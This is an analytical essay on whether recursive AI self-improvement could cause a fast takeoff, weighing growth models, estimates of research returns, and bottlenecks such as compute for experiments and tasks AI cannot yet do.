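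However, these calculations assume that every AI starts designing from scratch. As Gwern notes, an AI could copy itself, so it would never have to settle for a worse successor. If it can also build on its own design, it only has to do the work of improving it. Going from intelligence 2 to intelligence n then takes n² − 4 units of work instead of n². With the same four years per generation, the successors have intelligences of about 3.46, 5.08, 6.80 and 8.57. The gain settles at nearly 2 per generation, even though designing intelligence is still an N² problem. This version is more realistic, because AI developers reuse most of their code, data and methods.

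Naam thought difficulty could well rise exponentially, which is much steeper than N², as it does for some problems in chemistry and for finding the shortest route through a set of cities. In that case even an AI that built on its own design would improve more and more slowly. Gwern's main reply is that these results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while useful work rarely requires exact answers or involves the worst case. Programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible. Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem that stays hard however much computing power we have, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. The post *10 quick takes about AGI*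 similarly argues that complexity theory mainly describes how fully general solutions behave in the limit, which tells us little about the practical abilities of AI or people.

Gwern adds that small advantages can have large effects. In 2016 the best chess program had an expected score of about 94% per game against the highest-rated human player ever, which gives it a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Brains seem to show diminishing returns too, since a person has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat and some of those extra neurons must have added less than earlier ones. Yet people have changed the planet in ways no other animal could.

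A defender of Naam can fairly reply that much of this doesn't address his question, which was whether AI could keep improving itself quickly. Nobody doubts that a superhuman AI could be useful without solving every hard problem exactly, and finding a good approximate route through two million places doesn't settle whether it could improve itself quickly. But complexity theory doesn't settle that either, because its theorems apply to precisely defined problems, and nobody has defined "design a better mind" precisely enough to prove how hard it is. Researchers have to measure how quickly research gets harder as AI improves, and they usually express this as the returns to research effort.

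A related argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can always tell whether any possible program's behaviour has a given property. The argument is that this might mean an AI could never check that its successor was more intelligent. Fox finds that Rice's theorem can't in general settle whether machines have traits such as intelligence, so such checks may be possible. Developers also need only good evidence about the program they have just built, rather than a test that works on every possible program.

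Naam's argument limits how far AI can improve more than how quickly it does so. Even in the version where intelligence never gets past 4, it reaches 3.83 four generations after the first AI starts its own design work. That is almost four times the research ability of the entire team of human experts. If each generation took a week instead of four years, this would take a month. An AI that capable could easily be superhuman, and the takeoff would be just as fast even if the AI then stopped improving.

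### Generation time and infinite growth

Some models of self-improvement predict that AI's capability will become infinite on a particular date. They usually contain an equation like this one, where k is a constant:

rate of growth = k × capabilityᵖ

The growth exponent, p, determines the shape of the curve. If p is 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. If p is more than 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With p = 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Mathematicians call a point where a quantity becomes infinite a singularity, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term "singular growth" for growth that reaches such a point.

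The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the same pattern in 1985. He imagined AI researchers who run on computers and work on making computers faster. Whenever they double the speed of computers, they also double their own speed, so they need only half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

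If the first doubling of computer speed took two years and each later one took half as long as the one before, computers would be infinitely fast after four years. This can't happen, because the twenty-first doubling would have to take about a minute, including the time needed to design, manufacture and install the new chips.

Ord's theorem generalizes this. The generation time is how long one cycle of self-improvement takes, and each cycle improves AI by a finite amount, so AI's capability is still finite after any finite number of cycles. It can become infinite by a certain date only if AI completes infinitely many cycles before then, which requires the generation times to add up to a finite total, as Solomonoff's do. The gains must also add up to an infinite total, so they can't shrink too quickly. Ord proves that growth is singular exactly when both conditions hold.

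A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total time stays finite. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … years, grows very slowly but eventually passes any number, so there is no singularity. After ten years, AI has gone through more than 12,000 generations, each new one takes about 43 minutes, and its capability is still finite.

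Now suppose that nobody can ever get around Solomonoff's loop in less than a month:

| Time since the start | Doublings in Solomonoff's example | Doublings with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 1 |
| 3 years | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years 9 months | 4 | 4 |
| 4 years | Infinitely many | 6 |
| 5 years | – | 18 |

The minimum removes the singularity, but the researchers still double their speed twelve times in the fifth year, becoming 4,096 times faster than they were at the start of that year. If AI's research ability grew anything like this, it would be one of the fastest takeoffs anyone has seriously proposed.

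Growth can also be faster than exponential without being singular. Suppose each trip takes exactly a month and adds the square of AI's current capability. Starting from 2, capability goes to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and then 3,263,442 after four months. This growth is roughly double exponential, with the number of digits doubling on every trip. Capability would become infinite if the improvement were continuous, with p = 2 in the equation above, but it stays finite because the improvement comes in monthly steps. Ord argues that once we take the length of the loop into account, increasing returns normally produce this kind of growth and singular growth only in exceptional cases.

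He therefore warns against treating a rising growth rate as a sign of a coming singularity. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, the measure would never become infinite. After a year it would be about 310 times its starting value.

Ord's theorem refutes few people's views, because hardly anyone who uses these models thinks that capability will literally become infinite. They expect the equation to fit for a while and then stop fitting. Some measures of capability could even become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If a program's accuracy rises from 99% to 100%, for example, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite.

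Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might go through several phases. While people do the research, AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, the time between generations of AI falls and growth speeds up. Once that time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again at a much faster rate. Eventually it levels off, perhaps at the limits of intelligence itself, or much earlier because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data. A fast takeoff could happen entirely within the middle phases. Ord also points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year and could be dangerous.

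The existence of a minimum generation time does rule out some takeoffs. If AI needs a certain number of trips around the loop to get from human level to superhuman, and each has to finish before the next begins, then:

shortest possible takeoff = number of trips × shortest generation time

If AI needs six trips around an improvement loop and each takes at least a month, the takeoff lasts at least six months. That is far too long for Vinge's hard takeoff of under 100 hours or Bostrom's fast takeoff of minutes to days, but it still counts as fast by the one-year threshold. If each trip takes at least three months, the takeoff lasts at least eighteen months, and a fast one is impossible by this route. The loops that Ord lists range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to today's best chipmaking machines. He expects the shortest loops to run out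 of improvements quickly unless the model itself also gets better, and designing better training for a model currently takes months. A sceptic could prove that a fast takeoff is impossible by showing that AI needs many trips and can't make them much shorter, but Ord's theorem establishes neither.

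## The argument for rapid gains and the objection from diminishing returns

Self-improvement produces a fast takeoff only if successive generations of AI improve by enough, and soon enough, to go far past human level within about a year. Proponents have argued for this since 1965. The usual objection is that improvements get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones.

### Good, Chalmers and Bostrom

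I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, leading to an intelligence explosion. But a machine could be a much better designer than any person and still be unable to design anything much better than itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that even if AI could do all AI research by itself, ideas might become harder to find too quickly for an explosion to occur.

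In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill the gap with a premise called the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever intelligence rises, the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designers could then design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself. If every generation gains 10%, intelligence grows about tenfold in 25 generations (1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8) and a thousandfold in 73. The thesis doesn't specify how long a generation lasts, so the thousandfold gain could take about 17 months at one generation a week or 73 years at one a year.

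Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers suggests that the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed "nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so the example can't show what happens after dozens of rounds of improvement. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability don't simply rise together. Both objections are sound, and a single example from the 1930s and 1940s can't support a claim about every level of intelligence.

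Nick Bostrom's 2014 version allows the gains to vary:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into a system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The formula is close to a definition, so the argument depends on how the two quantities change as AI improves. Suppose AI does the design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, perhaps quite slowly. Bostrom also considers a case where recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling a system's intelligence halves the effort needed to improve it by one unit. Growth is then faster than exponential, and the equation gives a date on which intelligence becomes infinite.

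In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. We can reproduce these figures from three assumptions. People's effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months. They keep up that effort throughout. The system starts out contributing as much as they do, and contributes more as it becomes more intelligent. With intelligence I starting at 1 and time in months:

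rate of growth of I = (ln 2 ÷ 18) × I × (1 + I)

The 1 in the brackets is the people's effort and the I beside it is the system's own.

Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall because computing capacity has doubled roughly every 18 months, supposedly with about the same effort each time. Thorstad answers that the effort grew. Sustaining Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. A chip's capacity is also different from the intelligence of the programs that run on it. Thorstad is clearly right on this point, and the history of chips doesn't support the claim that intelligence could reach infinity in 18 months.

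### Did Bostrom assume the speed?

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a broader complaint. It calls Bostrom's reasons for a fast takeoff circular, because each one matters only if some part of the process is already fast:

- Bostrom suggests that one weak subsystem might hold an AI back until it passes a threshold, after which the whole system would improve suddenly. The post replies that this gives no reason to expect the subsystem to improve within days.
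- Bostrom suggests that the gap between a dim person and Einstein may be tiny on the scale of possible minds. The post replies that a short distance on this scale doesn't imply a short time.
- Bostrom suggests that an AI that had read little could quickly absorb a huge library. The post replies that the slow part is learning how to build such an AI, which comes before any reading.

One reader answered that any sensible measure of the distance between two levels of intelligence should be related to how long it takes to get from one to the other. That is fair, but the connection is weak: AI took about half a century to cross the human range in chess and about five years in parts of mathematics.

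Bostrom's argument isn't quite circular, because he can describe ways a takeoff could be fast without assuming that any of them will happen. But he also concludes that a takeoff lasting months or less, or at most a few years, is highly likely, and a list of possible ways can't establish that without some reason to think they are probable. Thorstad makes much the same criticism more carefully, granting that several of Bostrom's scenarios are plausible but denying that they would produce enough growth. For example, an AI might learn a lot from reading the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has access to what it contains.

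The post is less convincing about hardware. Bostrom thought that developers might suddenly move a promising AI onto much more hardware, and the post's reply is that they would never have left so much hardware idle. With today's methods, they wouldn't need to leave any idle, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that uses every chip for training can run a very large number of copies once training ends. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, puts the number at hundreds of thousands for a leading model of the time.

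Chan and colleagues make a similar estimate from the computing power that companies use to run models. OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow that this could be ten times too high or too low. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computation than today's models. Forethought warns that it might at first need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

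Most of the post's other arguments, such as that building factories and getting legal permits takes years, are aimed at takeoffs of hours or days. They are much weaker against an eight-month takeoff that consists mostly of software research.

### Harder ideas, physical limits and weak gains from hardware

Thorstad's own case against rapid growth includes the possibility of bottlenecks, along with three objections about how research and computing behave over time.

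The most important of these is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The careless fish near the surface go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by US regulators. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that handing the research to AI wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers.

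This is true, but it doesn't settle whether progress would slow down. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors. If the chips had been doing the research, and twice as many transistors had meant twice as much of it, research effort would have grown far faster than the difficulty of the work, and progress would have accelerated even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Real chips didn't do the research, and transistor counts don't measure research ability, so the example shows only that a sceptic has to say how quickly ideas get harder to find.

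Thorstad's second objection concerns physical limits. Engineers can push only so much power through a chip before it overheats, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These facts count against a takeoff that depends on ever better chips, but much less against a software-driven intelligence explosion, which by definition uses existing chips. Software must have limits too, but Forethought sees no reason to expect them just above human level. Developers will probably train the first AI that can do all AI research with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses before adulthood, which suggests that much more efficient ways of learning are possible.

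The remaining objection is that better hardware improves performance surprisingly little. A leading chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, computing power grew exponentially while performance grew only linearly.

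But whether the gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Progress in chess and Go was measured in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's predicted odds of winning by ten, so a program that gains the same number of points each year improves its odds exponentially. Thorstad challenges believers to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate now is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which Chan and colleagues report has doubled about every three months since 2024. Neither scale is obviously the right one, so the shape of such a curve is weak evidence by itself.

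Another reply avoids measuring intelligence. If a company makes its AI software twice as efficient, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips, even if no copy is smarter. Progress keeps its pace if twice as many AI researchers can find the next doubling in efficiency in the same time, and it accelerates if they need less time.

### Returns to research effort

Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both turn this reply into mathematics, using an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed in 1995 for technological progress in general. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a fixed amount of computing power. Let E be the amount of research labour. Then, leaving out a constant:

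rate of growth of A = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, progress less than doubles, because some researchers repeat each other's work or wait for each other. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, so each doubling of A takes the same amount of work. If β and λ are both 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last.

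Now suppose that AI does all the research. Research labour is then computing power multiplied by software efficiency. With computing power fixed, E is proportional to A, and substituting this into the equation gives, for some constant c:

rate of growth of A = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the equation for self-improvement with a growth exponent p of 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p is more than 1, which happens when λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio of the two:

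r = λ ÷ β, and so p = 1 + β(r − 1)

As long as ideas get harder to find, r is above 1 exactly when p is. When research effort grows steadily, the ratio r is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

The older arguments fit into this equation. Bostrom's constant recalcitrance gives p = 1, which is ordinary exponential growth. Chalmers's proportionality thesis also gives p = 1 if each generation takes the same time and gains the same percentage. Bostrom's falling recalcitrance gives p = 2. Without duplication, p = 2 requires β = 0, which means that ideas never get harder to find. Thorstad's objection therefore refutes this version of the argument, but it doesn't settle whether r is above 1.

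Suppose, for example, that AI does all the research, computing power is fixed, nobody duplicates work, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. At r = 1.5, the second doubling takes 2^(1/1.5) ≈ 1.59 times as much work as the first. Twice as many AI researchers do that work, so it takes 79% as long as the first doubling. At r = 0.7, the second doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, so it takes 35% longer than the first, even with the doubled workforce.

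| r | p | Second doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes | Time for all ten | Gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 8.1 months | 7.2 years | About 27 years | 3.4 times |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 4.8 months | 23 days | About 26 months | 4.9 times |
| 3 | 1.67 | 3.8 months | 3 days | About 16 months | 7.5 times |

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient. They could take two years or a generation, depending on whether r is above or below 1, which is why so much of the recent debate is about r.

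In the last column, r = 0.7 and r = 1.5 give similar gains in the first year, because acceleration takes time to build up. A value of r above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff. If AI has to become a hundred times as efficient to go from human level to superhuman, none of the cases in the table gets there within a year.

A value of r below 1 doesn't rule out a fast takeoff either. The first doubling could take much less than six months if millions of AI researchers suddenly joined a few thousand human ones. Forethought guesses that it might take a month or two. If it takes one month and r is 0.7, five doublings fit into about 300 days, and the software becomes roughly thirty times as efficient before progress becomes very slow. A sceptic who shows that r is below 1 still has to show that research wouldn't start out that fast, or that a thirtyfold gain wouldn't be enough for a fast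 takeoff. Nobody knows how large a gain would be enough, because efficiency measures how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power, which doesn't translate neatly into how good the work is.

### Estimates of r under full automation

Since AI doesn't yet do all AI research, researchers estimate r from human research. They compare how fast software has improved in a field with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. The most widely used recent figures come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Chan and colleagues report that its central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), and only the last lies entirely above 1.

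Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so p = 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. They take 4.5 months for the first one, which is roughly the recent pace, and round up to nine:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

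After about a year and a half, AI would make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. The calculation assumes that AI does all the research from the first day, that r never falls, and that nothing else holds progress back. It is cautious in one way, because it starts from the pace human researchers have set, with no initial jump from a much larger AI workforce.

The λ value of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by about 2.6, while economists usually expect duplicated work to keep the figure below 2. If we keep r at about 1.39 but set λ to 1, growth takes about 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times as fast. The conclusion still holds, but six months is a large difference when the threshold for a fast takeoff is one year.

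Forethought collected estimates for a wider range of fields, mostly from work by the research group Epoch:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Computer algorithms in general | About 4 |

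The last figure is very rough. It comes from dividing a typical improvement in algorithms of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate because the data leave out some kinds of progress. Counting improvements made after the main training, such as giving models better tools, might double r. Counting new abilities, and not just cheaper versions of old ones, might double it again. Their best guess is then about 1 to 4. They cut this to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers made this progress while their computing power was growing rapidly, and a software-driven explosion would lack that growth.

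None of these adjustments rests on much data. The one for computing power matters most, because it can move r from one side of 1 to the other. Ho and Whitfill work through a case in which computing power for experiments accounts for about two thirds of research effort and labour for the rest. Doubling the labour alone then multiplies research effort by only 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26%. That cuts r to about a third of its earlier value, which puts it below 1. Whether experiments limit research this much is a separate dispute about bottlenecks.

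Chan and colleagues list further reasons why r could be wrong in either direction:

- Existing estimates use the efficiency of *training* AI, but the size of an AI workforce depends more directly on the efficiency of *running* it.
- Some improvements pay off mainly in very large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps much less at small scale. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might find fewer improvements of this kind, and r would be lower.
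- Ho and Whitfill count researchers by counting the authors of published papers, which can miss people in neighbouring fields or include people who contributed little.
- A better AI may be worth more than its efficiency suggests, since a crowd of mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would. This would make r higher.

The equation may also not hold during an intelligence explosion. Economists have tested it on technologies that improve by a few percent a year, and AI would be improving far faster than that.

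Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there forever, because once software reaches its limits, more research achieves nothing and r is 0. Thorstad's best illustration of growth that failed to last is the human population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a faster-than-exponential curve to population history, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion. For a long time, more people produced more food and better technology, which supported still more people, but then families began choosing to have fewer children. Something similar could weaken the feedback in AI research. But the population still more than doubled after 1960, and an AI takeoff requires the feedback to last only for the number of doublings between human-level and superhuman AI.

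So believers in a fast takeoff haven't shown that r would be above 1 with computing power fixed, but the estimates don't support extreme scepticism either. To conclude from diminishing returns that a fast takeoff is extremely unlikely, a sceptic would have to be confident both that r is well below 1 and that research wouldn't start out very fast. Estimated ranges for r such as 0.5 to 2 don't justify that confidence.

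### How strong the loop is today

The figures from Ho and Whitfill and from Forethought describe what would happen if AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) ask whether the loop could already sustain itself with people still doing much of the work. They multiply three quantities:

1. how much software efficiency rises when research effort rises;
2. how much AI capabilities rise when software efficiency rises;
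3. how much research effort rises when AI capabilities rise.

If the product is more than 1, AI progress accelerates without any growth in computing power or human labour. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

They use 1 for the first quantity, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to that score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The loop would be just strong enough if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

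The third quantity is the hardest to measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Since 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, that is a gain of about 9% per point, well short of 15%. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research productivity by only about 50%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is probably too high, so the feedback loop may be weaker still. They also think the loop is getting stronger, because recent models have sped up research much more than early ones did.

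The result is sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that software efficiency has been growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. Cunningham and Whitfill, a co-author of both papers, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

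Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. Twelve years earlier, Naam argued that the difficulty of designing minds would prevent an explosion. Naam now relies on measurements, and concludes from the same kind of model that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop is that weak and Cunningham and colleagues' other figures hold, the 16 points between the two Claude models made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is not far from the 1.4 to 2 times gains from AI that technical workers reported to METR in early 2026. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely quickly compared with other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

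A loop that is too weak today is consistent with an r of 1.2 to 1.9, because today's loop includes the work people still do. Suppose AI took over that work, and doubling software efficiency then doubled research effort. With a first quantity of 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the loop would be exactly at the threshold. It would fall short if fixed computing power held research back, and pass the threshold if software responds to research more strongly than they assume. Naam's figure is good evidence that no self-sustaining explosion had begun by September 2026, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, because the loop's strength depends on how much of the research AI does.

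An explosion might also be hard to notice at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently derives a similar threshold and compares it to the reproduction number of an epidemic. If each improvement in AI leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research, the process amplifies itself. Just above the threshold, the amplification is so slow that it looks like ordinary progress. A company can also make progress very quickly by spending more on chips and staff while its loop stays below the threshold. The pace of progress alone therefore doesn't prove whether the loop is strong enough for an explosion.

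Burtsev also shows that measuring one company's loop can be misleading. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement at one leads to 0.7 further improvements there and, because ideas spread, 0.4 at the other. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more in total, which is enough to sustain an explosion that neither company could sustain alone.

A self-sustaining loop could still fail to produce AI that is superhuman at nearly everything. Cunningham and colleagues think the narrow abilities that speed up AI research are more likely to accelerate soon than the broad abilities that most other work requires. Some kinds of improvement also run out early. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. If most of the easy gains are like this, the loop would produce a spurt of progress and then stall. But a narrow system might discover a way for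 AI to learn new skills from far less experience, and broad abilities could then improve quickly.

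## Bottlenecks in computing, hard tasks, data and time

Estimates of r describe what happens when research labour multiplies and nothing else limits progress. But AI research also needs chips for experiments, people to do whatever AI can't, data to learn from, and time for training runs to finish. If one of these stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold, it could slow progress enough to stall a takeoff, even with r above 1.

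### Computing power for experiments

A new idea for training AI is of little use until someone tests it, and testing takes chips. In a software-driven intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so a growing number of AI researchers would have to share it. By thinking carefully, they might choose better experiments and run fewer of them, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

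Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If labour becomes 1% more expensive compared with computing power, companies use σ% more computing power per worker. Let K be the computing power available for experiments, L the amount of research labour, and γ (gamma) the weight on computing power. Then:

research effort = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

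This table shows what happens if labour grows, computing power stays fixed, and the two have equal weight. Research effort starts at 1.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | Just under 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

When σ is 0, extra labour is useless without more computing power, just as extra drivers are useless without more cars. Whenever σ is below 1, adding labour alone cannot raise research effort above a certain limit.

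Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what this means for self-improvement in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, r must still exceed 1 after being multiplied by labour's weight, so r falls to a third of its value when experiments account for two thirds of research effort. If σ is below 1, an explosion happens only if ideas get *easier* to find as research goes on. A fixed team of human researchers could then set one off too, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

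Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over that decade computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this they get a σ of 2.58, which would let AI researchers make up for scarce chips.

Their other analysis counts experiments instead of raw computing power. As the best models grow, experiments at close to full size need more computing power, and their price rose faster than wages. The companies kept paying for them, which suggests that labour was a poor replacement. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking can't replace a missing experiment at all.

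Data from the same companies over the same years support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the best models. The data are too weak to show which conclusion is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide their computing power, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The first estimate is also shaky, because σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated computing prices differently. They nonetheless call the results of such checks qualitatively similar.

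The height of the ceiling also matters. With a σ of 0.89 and equal weights, research effort could grow roughly 300-fold before reaching it. With a σ of 0.5 and only a tenth of the weight on computing power, research effort could grow tenfold. Either ceiling would prevent an explosion that sustains itself forever, but even a sudden tenfold rise in research effort could produce several years of progress within one year before the gains faded.

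AI researchers might also learn more from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu hold this factor constant, in effect assuming that AI gets no better than people at such predictions. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that more research could plausibly improve the method. They also acknowledge that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

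The history of AI gives some reason for that worry, because certain methods help mainly in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains how such methods can inflate estimates of r. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain came from the larger training run. If the company had used the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, the old ones might have needed just 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, which would make the new methods 2.5 times as efficient.

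Davidson thinks the error is probably small in practice, because companies are likely to measure progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. But even a small error can matter. In the invented example, the correction cuts the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.4 to just under 1.1.

A large automated workforce would also face a trade-off between the number and size of its experiments, which Davidson and James Tillman discuss in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). If ten million AI researchers split the chips among themselves, each could run only tiny experiments and might overlook an advance as important as the transformer. They could instead pool the chips for a few big experiments, but then most of them would have nothing to test.

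### Work that AI can't do yet

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work. The steps have to happen in sequence, and people still need 10 days for theirs. If AI works ten times as fast as people, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days. If it works a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days. Even if AI finishes its part instantly, the project takes 10 days, so speeding up 90% of the work without limit makes the whole at most ten times as fast:

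largest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work left to people

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It is a good reason to doubt anyone who concludes "our research will explode" from "AI writes nearly all our code". But the speedup is limited to tenfold only while people's share of the work stays at a tenth, and the limit rises to a hundredfold when that share falls to 1%.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds this moving limit into a model of AI research. The usual equation behind r treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share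 of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks.

An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough, because the slower of the two eventually limits the pace. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing for the tasks it does, but the tasks people do still limit overall progress. If AI becomes more capable without becoming more efficient, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

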